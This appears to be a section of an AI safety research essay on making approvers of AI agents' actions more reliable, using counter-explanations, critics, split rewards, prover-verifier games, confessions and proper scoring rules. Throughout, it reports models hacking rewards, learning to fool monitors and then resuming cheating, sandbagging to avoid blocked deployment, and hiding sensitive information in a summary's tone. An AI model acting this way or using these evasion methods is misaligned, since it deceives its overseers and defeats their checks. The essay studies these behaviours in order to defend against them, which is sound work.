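In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations, which are reasons why an AI's answer might be wrong. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer, decided again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

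GPT-4o wrote one or two reasons against each answer. Showing participants these reasons only when their trust was high (above 8) reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of their final decisions by 8–20%. Showing the reasons every time helped less. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw the reasons did worse than people who never saw them. Forcing people with high trust to pause for ten seconds also reduced over-reliance.

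A further experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered each question ten times. If any attempt had reached the other answer, people with high trust saw the reasoning from one such attempt. They switched to the model's wrong answers in 42.4% of cases, compared with 56.4% in the group that wasn't shown opposing reasoning. A designer could produce a case against an action just as easily by sampling a model several times.

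These groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the figures count only questions on which the participant first disagreed with the AI. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which approvers rarely do. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't predict trust well from how the interaction had gone, so a gate might need another cue for when to show a counter-explanation. A long run of approvals might be one, since Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

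### Model approvers and competing arguments

If the approver is a model, it may respond to how well each side argues as much as to which side is right. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had 20 configurations of language models judge 15 real court cases on which the original judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote the arguments. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the model judge, whichever side it argued. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 91% of the time.

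A critic that writes less well than the agent could fail to persuade the overseer even when it is right. To avoid this, a designer could have a single model, other than the agent, write the arguments both for and against the action.

The researchers also swapped the order of the two sides and, separately, gave each judge a single argument against its earlier verdict. The table shows how often five of the judges changed their verdicts.

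| Judge | After swapping the order | After one opposing argument | After one opposing argument, with its earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 19% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano was among the judges least affected by the advocates' skill, probably because it was often choosing almost at random. It changed more than half of its verdicts when the order of the arguments changed. An approver that reads a case for and a case against should judge them in both orders, and if its verdicts differ, a person should decide.

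The last column shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely to give way when it saw its earlier verdict, while GPT-5.1 was less likely to. If the approver in the blind-then-sighted protocol is a model, the second score should therefore come from a fresh run that includes the note but not the first score. Designers should also repeat the blind score. Even without any arguments, GPT-5 nano reached its usual verdict only 72% of the time, and someone reading the log could mistake such random changes for effects of the note.

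Hearing both sides doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped model judges whose starting view was right and hurt those whose starting view was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. When the judges heard only one advocate, they tended to defer to it, whatever they had believed before. An approver should be free to reject both arguments, as the judge can in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), because the arguments for and against an action, such as a deletion, can both be bad.

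### What a second explainer can get wrong

A second model may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the approver and a critic each miss 20% of bad deletions. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 4%. With a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they both miss a share

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share that each misses. With $\rho=0.5$, this comes to 12%, three times as many. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) finds that agreement among leading models acting as judges comes partly from their belonging to the same family, so a critic from another developer may be a better choice.

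People and AI systems also make some of the same errors. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second person rejected it only 47% of the time. People who received wrong AI advice after deciding for themselves kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Separate judgements were still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. But if a bad approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, higher average accuracy may not justify more errors when the AI is wrong.

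A separate model may also rationalize whatever action it sees. If asked to explain the deletion, it will probably say that the directory holds disposable files, since that is the usual reason for such a command. Cai and colleagues' judges became more lenient after reading explanations from a model that had never trained against them, so using a neutral author doesn't remove this problem. Forensic examiners sometimes use an evidence line-up, where they look for the match among decoys. A designer could similarly give the model several options, such as deleting the directory, moving it to another disk or leaving it alone, and ask for the merits of each without revealing which the agent proposed.

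An outside explainer may also lack information the agent has. It can list the directory itself, but it may not share an intuition the agent acquired in training, which is the informed oversight problem again. A copy of the agent would share that intuition but would also overlook the same things. For the deletion, I would use a different model and give it the agent's tool outputs, because the files matter more here than any intuition about them.

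Finally, a second opinion takes time and money. Under Berger and colleagues' rule, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. They suggest giving those cases to the most skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. If a critic's objection names one customer upload, the approver can check it in seconds by opening the file. Checking a page of general warnings about deleting directories would take at least as much effort as judging the deletion without them.

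## Rewarding a justification for accuracy instead of approval

An outside explainer may not know what the agent knows, so a designer may still want the agent's own justification for an action. The agent has a reason to slant that justification only if slanting it earns reward. The designer could therefore score the justification separately, so that the reward for it doesn't rise when the approver approves the action.

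### Splitting the reward

Suppose the agent chooses an action $a$ and then writes a note $e$. A language model produces both as a series of tokens (short pieces of text), and the training program can apply a different reward to each stretch of tokens. Leaving out the instantaneous reward, training then adjusts the network in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^{A}(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[h(s,a,e)\,\nabla\log\pi(e\mid s,a)\big]$$

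The approval score $r^A$ makes high-scoring actions more likely, and the accuracy score $h$ makes accurate notes more likely. The simplest version sets $h$ to zero, so approval trains the action's tokens and nothing trains the note. Alternatively, a frozen model, which is no longer trained, can write the note. Other versions reward notes that help a reader judge the action correctly, or notes that truthfully report what the agent has done.

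In the formula, the approver scores the action without reading the note. If it reads the note, a misleading note can still raise a bad action's score. In the earlier invented example, keeping the directory scores 6, while deleting it scores 3 with an accurate note and 7 with the false one. If a frozen writer attaches the false note to a share $q$ of deletions, deletion scores $3+4q$ on average, which exceeds 6 only when $q$ is above 75%. A writer that rarely attaches the false note would do little harm in this example, but the agent could still learn to prefer whichever actions its writer describes too favorably.

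The separation is also imperfect if one network writes both the action and the justification, because behavior learned for one can carry over to the other through the shared weights. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows this for reasoning traces. But with separate networks, the one that writes the justification has no direct access to whatever led the other to the action.

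### Training text that a reader can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that help a weaker reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The weaker model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote convincing solutions that were meant to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. In each new round, the team retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

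The table shows the reward for the helpful role in the version that worked best, where $v$ is how far a solution's verifier score exceeds the average for that problem.

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average | $+v$ | $-v$ |
| Less convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

Under approval training, a wrong solution earns more the more convincing it is. Here it costs the prover more.

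The team also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging the solutions. But over the rounds of the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

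Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which amounts to approval training with a retrained approver. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not get better at judging the solutions from round to round. This comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is only weak evidence that the reward for correctness made the difference.

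The method also depends on the size of the verifier. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to follow.

The helpful prover's accuracy tended to fall towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. Its final accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest that one model could find the answer while another writes the explanation.

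In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. The solver was right on 57.0% of problems alone and 56.9% with the translator, while a prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game was right on 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

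They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to judge. When the solver is wrong, their reward also usually gives the translator less for a text that makes the error obvious than for one that hides it, because the translator loses 2 points for any text less convincing than its average but at most about 1.7 points for a more convincing one.

Both games need problems with known answers. For deletions, a designer could build practice servers and plant customer uploads in some directories, and would then know which deletions were bad without running any. Zhu and colleagues' balanced measure could show whether notes trained this way help a new approver.

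### Rewarding the agent for admitting faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

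OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, so the model must have failed to admit a higher percentage of its misbehaviour. If it had misbehaved in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit one instance in five.

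In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. Users asked for text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting wrong answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

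Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the chances of success. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a hack passes 50% of the time, so hacking earns more reward. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but the model can easily show where its code cheats. If the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward.

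Rewarding accuracy depends on the judge not accepting denials too easily. Suppose the agent finds customer uploads in a directory and reports nothing wrong. If the judge can't open the directory and accepts 95% of denials but only 90% of admissions, the agent gets more reward for lying. Confessions are therefore most promising for faults the judge can confirm once someone points them out, and less promising for faults it can't check.

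In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers, but not that it did so to avoid a score that would have blocked its deployment. They also warn that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

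They see shared weights as an advantage here, because the model can draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer. They haven't yet measured how much this helps.

OpenAI asks for confessions after the answer, but a step-level approver would need one before the action runs. For the disk-space deletion, the agent might confess that the user asked for space but never agreed to lose this directory. If the approver reads this and refuses, the agent loses approval because it confessed, and training would discourage it from confessing again. In training, the approver should therefore score the deletion without seeing the confession. An approval gate could safely read the confession as long as the gate's decisions never become training data.

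### Rewarding text that predicts what the agent would do

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning traces that let a reader predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. They add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace produced with the cue and predicts the model's answer without it. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence more openly, then trains on rewrites that let the simulator predict correctly.

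The model may keep following the cue, but training rewards it for saying that it does. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's donut was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, the model reasons that it would normally say yes, states that it will go along with her opinion, and answers no.

On a set of logic questions, the simulator recognised 87% of cue-influenced answers, up from 12%, with less than 3% false alarms. Simply instructing a model to explain itself faithfully worked much less well. When another model altered the questions in more varied ways, predictions improved by at most about two percentage points. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Be Monitored* that all training and testing used questions with two possible answers.

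Training helped less with cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts combine the simulator's detection rate and its false alarms into one score out of 100. Training raised this score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. Evidence against an action is what an approver most needs to hear about. An agent trained this way might explain in its note that it relied on a file describing the directory as a cache, but not how it dealt with a file containing an instruction to keep the directory.

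Fu and colleagues trained models on a wider range of tasks, including open-ended ones, and generally made the models' traces easier to monitor. They also show that such gains can be ambiguous, because the model might have given the same answer without the cue. They therefore calculate upper and lower bounds on how often a monitor recognises answers that the cue caused. In one case, training raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points and lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22.

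To test the justification for the deletion, a designer could change the files in the directory and ask what the agent would propose then. This needs only the agent's proposals, so nothing has to be deleted. But it rewards the agent for describing its own behaviour accurately, even if that behaviour is deleting everything named "cache".

### Rewarding information about the output

Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows, since by their earlier result a trace that reveals nothing can't help a monitor. For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces and outputs. The reward for a trace $z_i$ with output $o_i$ is based on

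$$\log\pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\Big(\frac1{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x)\Big)$$

This compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability across all the traces. If the probability is 0.8 after its own trace and 0.3 on average, the value is $\log(0.8/0.3)\approx0.98$. If it is 0.8 after every trace, the value is zero.

The experiments used three tasks, each with a built-in loophole. In a coding task, the agent could write code that passed only the two tests it had seen. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In a task translating theorems into the formal language Lean, any translation with valid syntax passed, even if it was meaningless.

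In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the agent learned to write traces that looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then to exploit the loophole in its output. It did this even when the reward didn't include a monitor's score. Adding a reward for convincing a monitor made the monitor less accurate in all three tasks. In the coding task, the agent cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

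When the team added the information reward, the agent stopped cheating in the coding task and never started in the mathematics task. In the Lean task, it still cheated, but less. The monitor's final accuracy in coding and mathematics was close to what it reached with a reward that used the true labels.

An agent might earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, a difference they don't consider meaningful.

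The reward suits a monitor that reads the trace but not the output. A step-level approver already sees the deletion command, so it would gain little from a justification trained this way.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

The agent's claim that no service will fail can be scored once the designer knows what happened. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting what it really believes. The quadratic rule charges a penalty of $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an agent that believes the probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

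$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Suppose the agent believes there is a 10% chance that a service will fail.

| Forecast | Penalty if a service fails | Penalty if none fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.130 |

Even a small reward for approval leads the agent to understate risk. If each percentage point of forecast risk also adds 0.001 to the agent's loss through lower approval, its total loss is lowest at $p=q-0.05$, so it reports 5% when its actual estimate is 10%. The designer therefore has to keep approval out of the forecast's reward entirely.

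Forecasts of rare failures also take a long time to score. If the true risk is 10%, the penalty for forecasting 1% is on average only 0.0081 higher than for an honest forecast. It would take roughly 180 deletions to distinguish that difference from chance.

### Outcomes and step-level approval

A forecast can only be scored against an outcome, and MONA's approval must not depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed why in their loan experiment, where an agent summarizes an application and then decides from the summary. They built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

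The MONA agent scored about 0.4 when its approval came from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to the loan decisions. The team then replaced the monitor's approval with a simulated outcome. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimized only one step ahead, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to, and nationality again affected the decisions.

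No experiment seems to have tested whether a designer can avoid this by scoring only the text on outcomes, so the rest of this argument relies on reasoning alone. Suppose first that the forecast's score also trained the action. With accurate forecasts, an action with a 10% risk of breaking a service would bring the agent an average penalty of 0.09, while an action certain to break it would bring none. The agent could therefore improve its score by making its forecasts come true.

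Splitting the reward removes that direct incentive, because the forecast's score no longer trains the choice of action. But the forecast can still influence the outcome through anyone who reads it. If an exaggerated forecast leads the approver to refuse a deletion, there is no outcome to score it against, so the agent isn't penalized for exaggerating. The forecast also stays in the agent's record of the session, where it could affect later actions. In training, the program should therefore hide the forecast from the approver and from the agent's later steps. Shared weights would remain a problem unless a separate network wrote the forecast.

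Splitting the reward wouldn't have helped in the loan task, because the summary was both the text and the action. Even with a separate explanatory note, if training had rewarded the note for helping a reader predict the rewarded decision, the highest-scoring note would have revealed the applicant's nationality. An accuracy score is useful only if it measures the right outcome, so a forecast should concern a specific event, such as whether a service fails within a month, rather than the agent's reward.

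A designer could also train a separate forecaster on the outcomes of completed deletions, freeze it, and let the approver consult it about new ones. The approval would then use past outcomes but not the outcome of the action under review. The agent could still look for deletions whose risks the forecaster underestimates, and the designer would have to retrain the forecaster as the agent's proposals changed.
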